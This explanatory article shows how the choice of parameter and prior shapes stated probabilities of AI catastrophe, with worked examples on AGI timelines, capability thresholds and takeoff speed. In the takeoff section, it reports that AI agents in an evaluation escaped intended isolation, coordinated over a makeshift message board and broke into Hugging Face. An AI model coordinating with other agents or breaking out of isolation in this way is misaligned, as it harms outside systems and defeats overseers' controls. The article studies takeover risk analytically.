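# How the choice of parameter shapes stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

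## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe depends on

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a person's, survey's or model's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. People in the field often call it p(doom). According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as a joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community with a long interest in AI risk, and reached a wide public in 2023.

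Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe range from zero to almost 100%. They differ partly because people disagree about how AI works and how governments and companies will behave, and partly because people define catastrophe differently. They also depend on which unknown quantity people assign probabilities to, and on what scale, a choice people rarely state. Two people who know equally little about the same future can reach very different probabilities of catastrophe if they describe that future with different quantities and each treats every value of their chosen quantity as equally likely.

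Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe drew unusual attention in the autumn of 2026. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that the post provoked a strong reaction. The same month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the 10–20% figure given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had no basis in science or research. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He said he gives a number to convey how serious the risk is, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who came to the subject late, calls himself far too uncertain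 to argue for any position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of the best-known individual figures. Groups of forecasters have produced others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of an expert panel from May and June 2026. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology, discusses a tournament from late 2022. In it, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) spent months trying to persuade one another.

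| Who | Stated probability | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | not stated | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom" | not stated | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | next few decades | 凤凰网 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | next decade | Harford |
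| Expert panel 2026, median, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same panel, if AI progress is slow | 2% | the same | by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, median | 3% | human extinction | by 2100 | AI as Normal Technology |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament, median | 0.38% | human extinction | by 2100 | AI as Normal Technology |
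| AI systems acting as forecasters, 2026 | under 5% | about a billion deaths | by 2050 | Harford |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | "doom" | not stated | Cosmos Institute |

The numbers in the column are answers to different questions. The panel's event leaves up to nine tenths of humanity alive. Some people who say "doom" mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The numbers can also differ in what they are conditional on. Economists who write p(doom) typically mean the chance of human extinction this century. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish this from the chance of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If no other kind of AI could cause extinction, someone who puts the conditional chance at 20% and the chance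 of transformative AI this century at 50% has an unconditional figure of 10%, and could honestly give either 20% or 10% as their p(doom).

Stated probabilities vary even when forecasters use the same definition. In the 2022 tournament, everyone forecast the same event by the same date, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

### A degree of belief without a track record

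The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes at least three concepts of probability: the support that evidence lends to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical property of some system, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a person's degree of confidence that one will happen.

As an example of an ordinary risk figure, the Cosmos Institute essay describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, calculated from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation and test it against the next year's deaths. A probability of AI catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because there are no records of civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves.

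A forecaster's record on other questions is only limited evidence that their probability of AI catastrophe is accurate. Elections resemble earlier elections, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to an event without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to illustrate a second, purely statistical problem. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it exactly, and the other does the same except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. He overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand, but the usual scoring rules would not distinguish the two forecasters over any realistic number of forecasts. We therefore cannot use a good record to determine whether someone's 1% should be 0.0001%.

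In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A related and more recent term, deep uncertainty, describes situations in which people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. AI catastrophe fits that description. The Cosmos Institute essay seems to go too far in concluding that a figure which ranges from 0 to 99% depending on the speaker is about as useful as no figure. People regularly act on poorly grounded beliefs, often because they must, and one can still ask what a given number is based on.

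A stated probability of AI catastrophe depends heavily on the prior, the probability distribution a person holds before considering the evidence in question. The rules of probability require beliefs to be consistent (the chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe must add up to 100%), and Bayes' theorem specifies how new evidence should change them, but neither determines the prior. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts depend largely on the prior because so little evidence exists that could change anyone's mind. The tournament is consistent with this, since its organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

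People who want a starting probability distribution that expresses ignorance usually choose a uniform or a log-uniform prior. A uniform prior gives equal probability to equal intervals of the chosen quantity. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. If a quantity lies between 1 and 1,000, a uniform prior gives it a 90% chance of exceeding 100 and less than a 1% chance of falling below 10. A log-uniform prior gives a one-third chance to each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

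### The principle of indifference and the cube factory

Both shapes rest on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. The idea dates back to the founders of probability theory, and John Maynard Keynes, who was critical of it, gave it its name. It works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and a player knows nothing else, a probability of one third for each door is hard to dispute.

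Problems arise when the unknown is a continuous quantity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. An observer who knows nothing else about the factory has three ways to estimate the chance that the next cube's edge is at most 1 centimetre.

- Edge length lies between 0 and 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
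- The area of a face lies between 0 and 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has a face of 1 square centimetre. If every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4.
- Volume lies between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and the same cube has a volume of 1. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

The observer learns nothing new about the cube between the first answer and the third, and only describes the question differently. Reiff explains in *The Cube Factory Paradox* that a factory that picks volumes at random makes cubes whose edge lengths cluster towards 2 centimetres.

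The series continues past volume. If the observer treats the edge raised to the power k as uniform, for any positive k, the answer is (1/2)^k. With k = 10 it is 0.1%, and with k = 1/10, the tenth root of the edge, it is 93%. The same ignorance can therefore produce almost any probability, including a range about as wide as that of published estimates of AI catastrophe. Nobody would describe a cube by the tenth root of its edge, but that is a judgment about which quantities are natural, and the observer has to supply it because the principle of indifference does not contain it.

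A precursor of van Fraassen's puzzle came from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1889 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

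Not everyone accepts that these puzzles damage the principle. *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*, by the statistician William Briggs, rejects them all. Other defenders look for a rule that picks out the right scale, and Jeffreys priors are the best-known result. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone in complete ignorance should state an imprecise probability (a range instead of a single number) or no probability at all. The defence that probably persuades most people is that the principle has limits and the three doors fall inside them, though this leaves open whether questions about AI do too.

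### Why a flat prior in one quantity slopes in another

The arithmetic behind the cubes is the change-of-variables formula. Let x be one description of the unknown, with probability density p(x), and let y be another, which rises steadily (or falls steadily) as x rises. Then the density of y is

q(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|

A small interval of x and the matching interval of y contain the same possibilities, so they must have the same probability. If switching from x to y makes the interval three times as wide, the density there must fall to a third of its value.

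In the cube example, a uniform prior on volume v has density 1/8 between 0 and 8. Since v = s³, where s is the edge length, a small change in s changes v by 3s² times as much, so the density of the edge length is 3s²/8. An edge near 2 centimetres is then four times as likely as one near 1 centimetre, comparing small intervals of equal width. Someone who chooses a flat prior on volume has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that longer edges are more likely than shorter ones.

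A flat prior stays flat under a change of parameter only if the change stretches every part of the range by the same factor. Switching from centimetres to feet does this, but squares, cubes, reciprocals and logarithms stretch some parts of the range more than others. The logarithm is the most common case. A prior that is flat in log x has a density in x proportional to 1/x, so the density is ten times as high at 10 as at 100.

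### From a prior to a probability of catastrophe

An argument about AI risk turns into a probability by much the same route. It needs an unknown quantity x, a prior p(x) over its possible values, and a region C of values that lead to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is the share of the prior that falls inside the region:

P(catastrophe) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all x in C

Often catastrophe is assumed to follow whenever x exceeds a threshold t. If x lies between a and b, a uniform prior then gives a probability of catastrophe of (b − t)/(b − a), while a log-uniform prior gives ln(b/t)/ln(b/a). A sharp threshold is a simplification. If the danger rises gradually with x, the probability is the integral of p(x) times the chance of catastrophe at x, and it still depends on the scale on which the prior is uniform.

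Few people who state a probability have written down a model like this, and some, including Hinton, describe their figures as gut feeling. The mechanism is a reconstruction that can show how far two people would differ if they agreed on the range and threshold and differed only in the scale. It cannot show that any particular person got a number that way.

How much they would differ depends first on the width of the range. In each row below, the threshold is halfway along the range, so the uniform prior always gives 50%.

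| Range of x | Threshold | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 | 110 | 50% | 48% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 50% | 26% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 500.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | 50% | 5% |

The choice of scale for a parameter matters little when its largest possible value is only 20% above its smallest. When the largest is a thousand times the smallest, the choice of scale changes the probability from 50% to 10%.

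The gap between the two priors also depends on where the threshold lies. On the range from 1 to 1,000, it is widest for a threshold near 145, far below the midpoint. If catastrophe requires a value above 145, the uniform prior gives 86% and the log-uniform prior 28%. Towards either end of the range, the gap shrinks in percentage points but can be large as a ratio. If catastrophe requires a value below 2, for example, the uniform prior gives 0.1% and the log-uniform prior 10%. For a reader who cares whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in ten, the choice of scale matters most when the dangerous values occupy a small part of the range.

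Good data can nearly eliminate the disagreement caused by the choice of parameter. Suppose catastrophe follows if the quantity is above 210, and a measurement gives 200 with a standard error of 10. Before the measurement, the uniform prior gives a 79% chance of catastrophe and the log-uniform prior gives 23%. Afterwards, the figures are about 16% and 15%. They converge because the log-uniform prior is also nearly flat over the few dozen units that remain plausible after the measurement.

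## Capability level and arrival date

Many arguments about AI catastrophe involve a capability threshold below which AI systems cannot overpower humanity and above which they might. To turn such an argument into a probability, researchers need a scale for capability, but capability has no natural unit. They mostly use scores on tests (benchmarks), the amount of computation used to train a system, or the length of the tasks a system can complete.

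Suppose the best AI system of 2040 will be between 1 and 1,000 times as capable as some baseline system, and that danger starts at 100 times the baseline. As before, a uniform prior on this range puts 90% of the probability above 100, and a log-uniform prior puts 33% there. The table below adds priors that are uniform on other quantities. In the table, a system of capability x has a test score of x/(x + h), where h is the capability that earns half marks.

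| Prior uniform on | Chance of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Square of capability | 99% |
| Capability | 90% |
| Square root of capability | 71% |
| Logarithm of capability | 33% |
| Score on a hard test (h = 300) | 68% |
| Score on a medium test (h = 30) | 21% |
| Score on an easy test (h = 10) | 9% |

Changing only the difficulty of the test moves the probability from 9% to 68%. On the easy test, a system at the danger threshold scores 91%, so all the dangerous systems fall in the top 9 points of the scale, and a uniform prior on scores gives that range a probability of only 9%.

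One advantage of the log-uniform prior is that it gives 33% whether one measures capability, its square or its square root, because raising a number to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a constant. Two people who disagree about whether one system is ten times or a hundred times as capable as another can still agree on the probability if one person's scale is a power of the other's, a condition that test scores do not meet.

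### The units researchers use

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have therefore also relied on two measures that have no maximum. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

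Researchers plot both on logarithmic axes because both have grown by roughly constant ratios. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a 3.3-fold increase each year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates the growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. The errors are also ratios. For example, METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, is 2.3 times its central estimate.

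A model's time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and about one hour for 80%, a 14-fold difference. Time horizons are also hard to calibrate for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

A steady trend on a logarithmic axis is a good reason to use logarithms when predicting when AI will reach a given level, but it isn't evidence about which level is dangerous. The danger could begin with tasks that take a day or tasks that take a year, and the trend doesn't imply that every doubling in between is equally likely to contain the threshold.

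The trend connects capability to dates. If horizons double every seven months, they grow a hundredfold in 3.9 years and a thousandfold in 5.8. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive on any date in those 5.8 years has in effect chosen a log-uniform prior on the dangerous level of capability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

If only AI above some capability level can cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 cannot exceed the probability that AI reaches that level by 2100. Someone who knows how long researchers have tried to build such AI, but nothing about how AI works, could start with Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability that it arrives by then.

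Treat each year as a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and give p a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the density of p after n failures is then (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total probability 1. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

P(success on the next trial) = ∫₀¹ p · (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

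If s of the n trials have succeeded, the same reasoning gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

The rule extends to any beta prior, a family of distributions with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Here a and b act as the numbers of imaginary successes and failures. After s real successes and f real failures, the distribution is again a beta distribution, with a + s and b + f in place of a and b, so the chance of success on the next trial is

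(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1.

Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 64 years of failure to build human-level AI, Laplace's rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. The rule gives much less plausible results when applied in 1956, when it would have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Treating each month, rather than each year, as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%, because a uniform prior on the monthly chance of success is not uniform on the yearly chance. By 2020 this difference had disappeared, and monthly trials also gave a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

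### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule. His report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe if they have been isolated since 1956 and have heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

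The first step is to replace Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first trial with something more sensible. Davidson calls this input the first-trial probability. By comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he arrives at 1/300 for a calendar year, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. A second input, the number of virtual successes v, determines how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is

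1/(N + n/v)

This is the beta rule with a = v and a + b = vN. With v = 1, the value Davidson mostly uses, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 4.2% by 2036. The 64 years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is weak evidence against it arriving soon.

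Besides calendar years, Davidson considers two other definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in total researcher-years spent on AI and a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He uses percentages because he is uncertain about the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. Under these definitions, faster growth means more trials per year. In his central case, AI research grows 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

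For compute, Davidson started with the amount one dollar would buy in 1956. The largest training run had grown from that amount by nearly 18 factors of ten by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 for about $4.6 million. He expected the price of compute to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered two possible costs for the largest run by then, $100 million and $100 billion.

These assumptions isolate the effect of the unit. If the first-trial probability is high enough that the record of failures dominates the estimate, the chance of AGI by 2036 is close to m/(n + m), the share of all trials up to 2036 that had not yet happened in 2020.

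| Unit of effort | Units up to 2020 | Units from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Tenfold increase in compute, $100 million run | 17.7 | 3.3 | 16% |
| Tenfold increase in compute, $100 billion run | 17.7 | 6.3 | 26% |
| Compute equal to GPT-3's, $100 million run | 1 | about 2,200 | over 99.9% |

Dividing the tenfold increases into 1% steps would multiply both counts by the same number and leave the probability unchanged. Switching from ratios to absolute amounts of compute puts the probability of AGI by 2036 close to 1, even with the lower spending assumption. The choice of percentage steps therefore affects the result, and it keeps the compute version close to the calendar version.

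Davidson's own results for AGI by 2036 are lower, because his first-trial probabilities are more sceptical.

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the increase in the compute row comes from giving half the weight to a later starting date, when the computing power of a human brain first became affordable. To combine the rows, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more favourable inputs gave 18% and 35%. He set the weights by intuition and says that other people using the framework would reach different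 results.

### The forecast in late 2026

Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and he lists this among its weaknesses. The framework was a reasonable way to find a starting point in 2021, but by late 2026, when AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, it leaves out most of what people know about how close AGI is.

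The calendar version moves in the wrong direction. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more years of failure to build AGI, its probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, while forecasts that use evidence about AI have moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on compute now have central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers they cite has a later median, 2047, but that is 13 years earlier than the median in the survey a year before.

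In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term, and 76% of the probability falls in the first three, which end in January 2037. Davidson gave 8% for a similar or lower level of capability over almost the same period.

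Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best current systems already qualify as AGI. He sets a higher bar but agrees that the matter is debatable. If the article is right, an event has occurred to which Davidson's central calendar version gave a probability of less than 2%. One event cannot refute a probability, and 2036 is still ten years away, but 8% for AGI by that year now looks much too low.

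The difference affects stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. If AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, Davidson's 8% gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036, and Kokotajlo's 76% gives about 15% by January 2037.

### Whether more uncertainty means later dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejects the argument people sometimes make that anyone who expects AGI soon should move towards later dates simply because they might be wrong. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue about a 2020 Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra, in which an invented character called Humbali makes this argument. Cotra estimated how much compute advanced AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. The blog essay *Biological Anchors* summarises her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50%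 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner. Humbali objects that an earlier forecast puts more probability on each year and so has lower entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Humbali says that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy and so expect AGI later.

Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would support much longer timelines. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so an ignorant observer might expect it to take about 50,000 more. Laplace's rule gives the same result, because it puts the median wait at about the time already passed. Such a forecast has far higher entropy than Cotra's, but it also implies a chance of about 98% that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali admits that he would call anyone who said that overconfident. He then falls back on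 claiming that a median about 30 years away is as uncertain as anybody could be, which amounts to treating his own estimate as the neutral one.

The mistake lies in treating entropy as a property of the forecast alone. For a continuous quantity x, the general definition is

H(p) = −∫ p(x) · ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

where m is the base measure, a weighting of the possible values that someone has to choose beforehand. Humbali's version gives every year equal weight. If nothing else constrains the forecast and the weights add up to 1, entropy is highest when p equals m, so maximising it only returns the weighting one started with.

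Changing the base measure can reverse Humbali's conclusion. For example, if AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now, replacing a uniform prior on the waiting time with a log-uniform one can have this effect.

| Prior on the waiting time | Median | Entropy with equal weight per year | Entropy with equal weight per ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 50 years | 4.60 | 0.94 |
| Log-uniform | 10 years | 3.83 | 1.53 |

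Moving towards higher entropy raises the median from 10 years to about 50 if each year gets equal weight, but lowers it from about 50 years to 10 if equal ratios of time get equal weight.

Equal weights make sense for a shuffled deck because swapping two cards leaves the player in the same position. Years do not have this symmetry, because reversing their order would describe a very different future. If the future is unlimited, there is also no maximum-entropy forecast under equal weight per year, since the probability can always be spread over more years. Any cut-off largely determines the answer.

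Humbali's conclusion can still be right for a particular person. If someone expects AGI soon because of one argument, and that argument fails, their remaining evidence may support a later date.

### The case for broad distributions

As Yudkowsky acknowledges, Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, defends Cotra's estimate as a soft upper bound in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argues that once one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. He grants that this gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. His own median was around 2060, and he says he tends to adjust towards later dates because early ones carry a burden of proof. That adjustment seems harder to defend, since it needs a reason for making late arrival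 the default.

In the Forethought essay, Ord defends broad distributions on the grounds that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that most of them have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, has a median of 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. A broad distribution covers early dates as well as late ones, and Ord warns governments against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date they prefer.

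People who agree that the distribution should be broad can still disagree about where its middle should be. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay *Broad timelines* agrees with him about breadth but gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after the essay's publication in March 2026. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress.

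That interval extends 9 years below the median and 88 above it. It is closer to symmetric on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, since the median is 4 times the lower end and the upper end is about 8 times the median. Interpolating on that scale gives a chance of about 86% that transformative AI arrives by 2100, compared with Davidson's 20% for AGI. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 20% in both cases, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is about 17% on Ord's dates and 4% on Davidson's.

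## Takeoff speed

The 20% chance of catastrophe after arrival in that comparison could vary by scenario. Many researchers think it depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and especially on how long takeoff lasts.

A fast takeoff is usually considered more dangerous because it leaves people less time to notice and correct failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If AI made several years of progress while people investigated such an incident, the findings would come too late to influence the next systems.

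*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton, 2026) adds that defences often depend on slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord argues that larger jumps between successive models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

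### Duration and speed

Suppose takeoff lasts between 0.1 and 10 years, and catastrophe has a probability of 60% if takeoff lasts less than a year and 10% otherwise. If F is the chance of a takeoff that lasts less than a year, then

P(catastrophe) = 0.6F + 0.1(1 − F) = 0.1 + 0.5F

Someone who has no idea how long takeoff will last might treat every duration as equally likely. Durations under a year take up 0.9 of the 9.9 years in the range, so F is 9% and the probability of catastrophe is about 15%.

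Someone else might think about speed, which is 1 divided by the duration and also ranges from 0.1 to 10, measured in takeoffs per year. Fast takeoffs have speeds between 1 and 10, which cover 9 of the 9.9 units in that range. If every speed is equally likely, F is 91% and the probability of catastrophe is about 55%.

Each of these people has a uniform prior on one quantity, which implies a prior that favors some values of the other. A uniform prior on speed implies a density for duration proportional to 1/duration², by the change-of-variables formula. A takeoff of about 0.1 years is then 10,000 times as likely as one of about 10 years, comparing small intervals of equal width. The median takeoff lasts 2.4 months under this prior and just over five years under the uniform prior on duration.

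A log-uniform prior gives a 50% chance of a fast takeoff and a 35% chance of catastrophe, whichever quantity one starts from. The logarithm of 1/d is minus the logarithm of d, so switching from duration to speed reverses the logarithmic scale without stretching any part of it. In terms of densities, a log-uniform prior on duration d is 1/(d · ln 100). If v = 1/d is the speed, then |dd/dv| = 1/v², and the density of v is

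(v/ln 100) · (1/v²) = 1/(v · ln 100)

This is the log-uniform prior on speed. It avoids the disagreement between the two uniform priors, but it still depends on the shortest and longest takeoffs we allow. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for four ranges.

| Range of durations | Uniform on duration | Log-uniform | Uniform on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 years | 15% | 35% | 55% |
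| 0.01 to 10 years | 15% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.1 to 100 years | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 to 10 years | 13% | 22% | 36% |

Extending the range to takeoffs of about four days raises the log-uniform figure by 8 points, and ruling out takeoffs of less than six months lowers it by 13. A takeoff that stalls forever is harder to include because a logarithmic scale cannot represent its infinite duration or its speed of zero.

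### The gap in Davidson's compute-centric model

Researchers who model takeoff mostly put priors on the quantities they think determine its duration, so they also have to choose a scale for those quantities. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. An important parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them, because a wider gap makes takeoff last longer.

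As with arrival dates, a log-uniform prior on the gap would be a uniform prior on how long takeoff lasts if effective compute grew at a constant rate. Suppose the gap is at most a factor of a million and effective compute grows a hundredfold each year, so that takeoff lasts at most three years. The log-uniform prior gives a one-third chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. A uniform prior on the gap gives a chance of about one in 10,000, because it puts almost all of its probability on gaps larger than a hundredfold. The relation is less exact in Davidson's model, because growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

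Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the parameters. It also gives results for 10,000 random samples of them, and for a second set that uses a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate everything.

### Returns to research

Later work focuses on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, even without more chips. The parameter that determines whether progress accelerates or fizzles is usually the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

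Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the previous doubling, which is shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. Another central estimate, from computer chess, is 0.83. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give a central estimate of 1.89 from language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they regard the available data as weak and the models used for such estimates as misspecified. The next table shows what each value would imply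 for ten doublings of efficiency, a roughly thousandfold gain, if the first doubling took a month and nothing else slowed progress.

| r | Basis | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | low end of the range | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.83 | computer chess | 1.15 | 21 months |
| 1.2 | computer vision | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 1.89 | language models | 0.72 | 3.5 months |
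| 3.6 | high end of the range | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

Davidson and Houlden's range is symmetric in ratios, since 1.2 is three times the low end and a third of the high end. A log-uniform prior over that range gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, while a uniform prior on r gives 81%. One could also use 1/r, the number of doublings of research needed for one doubling of efficiency, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A uniform prior on 1/r gives 33%.

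An explosion must also have an end point, because software cannot become more efficient forever. Davidson and Houlden estimated this limit by interviewing people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of the two agreed that their range for the limit could reasonably be much wider, which would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

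### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that r alone is not enough. The efficiency of AI researchers must grow fast enough, and their capability must also grow fast enough to take over the remaining human tasks, or those tasks will limit overall progress. Each condition requires its own returns ratio to exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

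Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency growth and time-horizon growth have log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), two other inputs have log-uniform distributions, and the last two have uniform ones. The width of each distribution reflects published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Because this is only the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the evidence, Tadepalli declines to call it the probability of an explosion.

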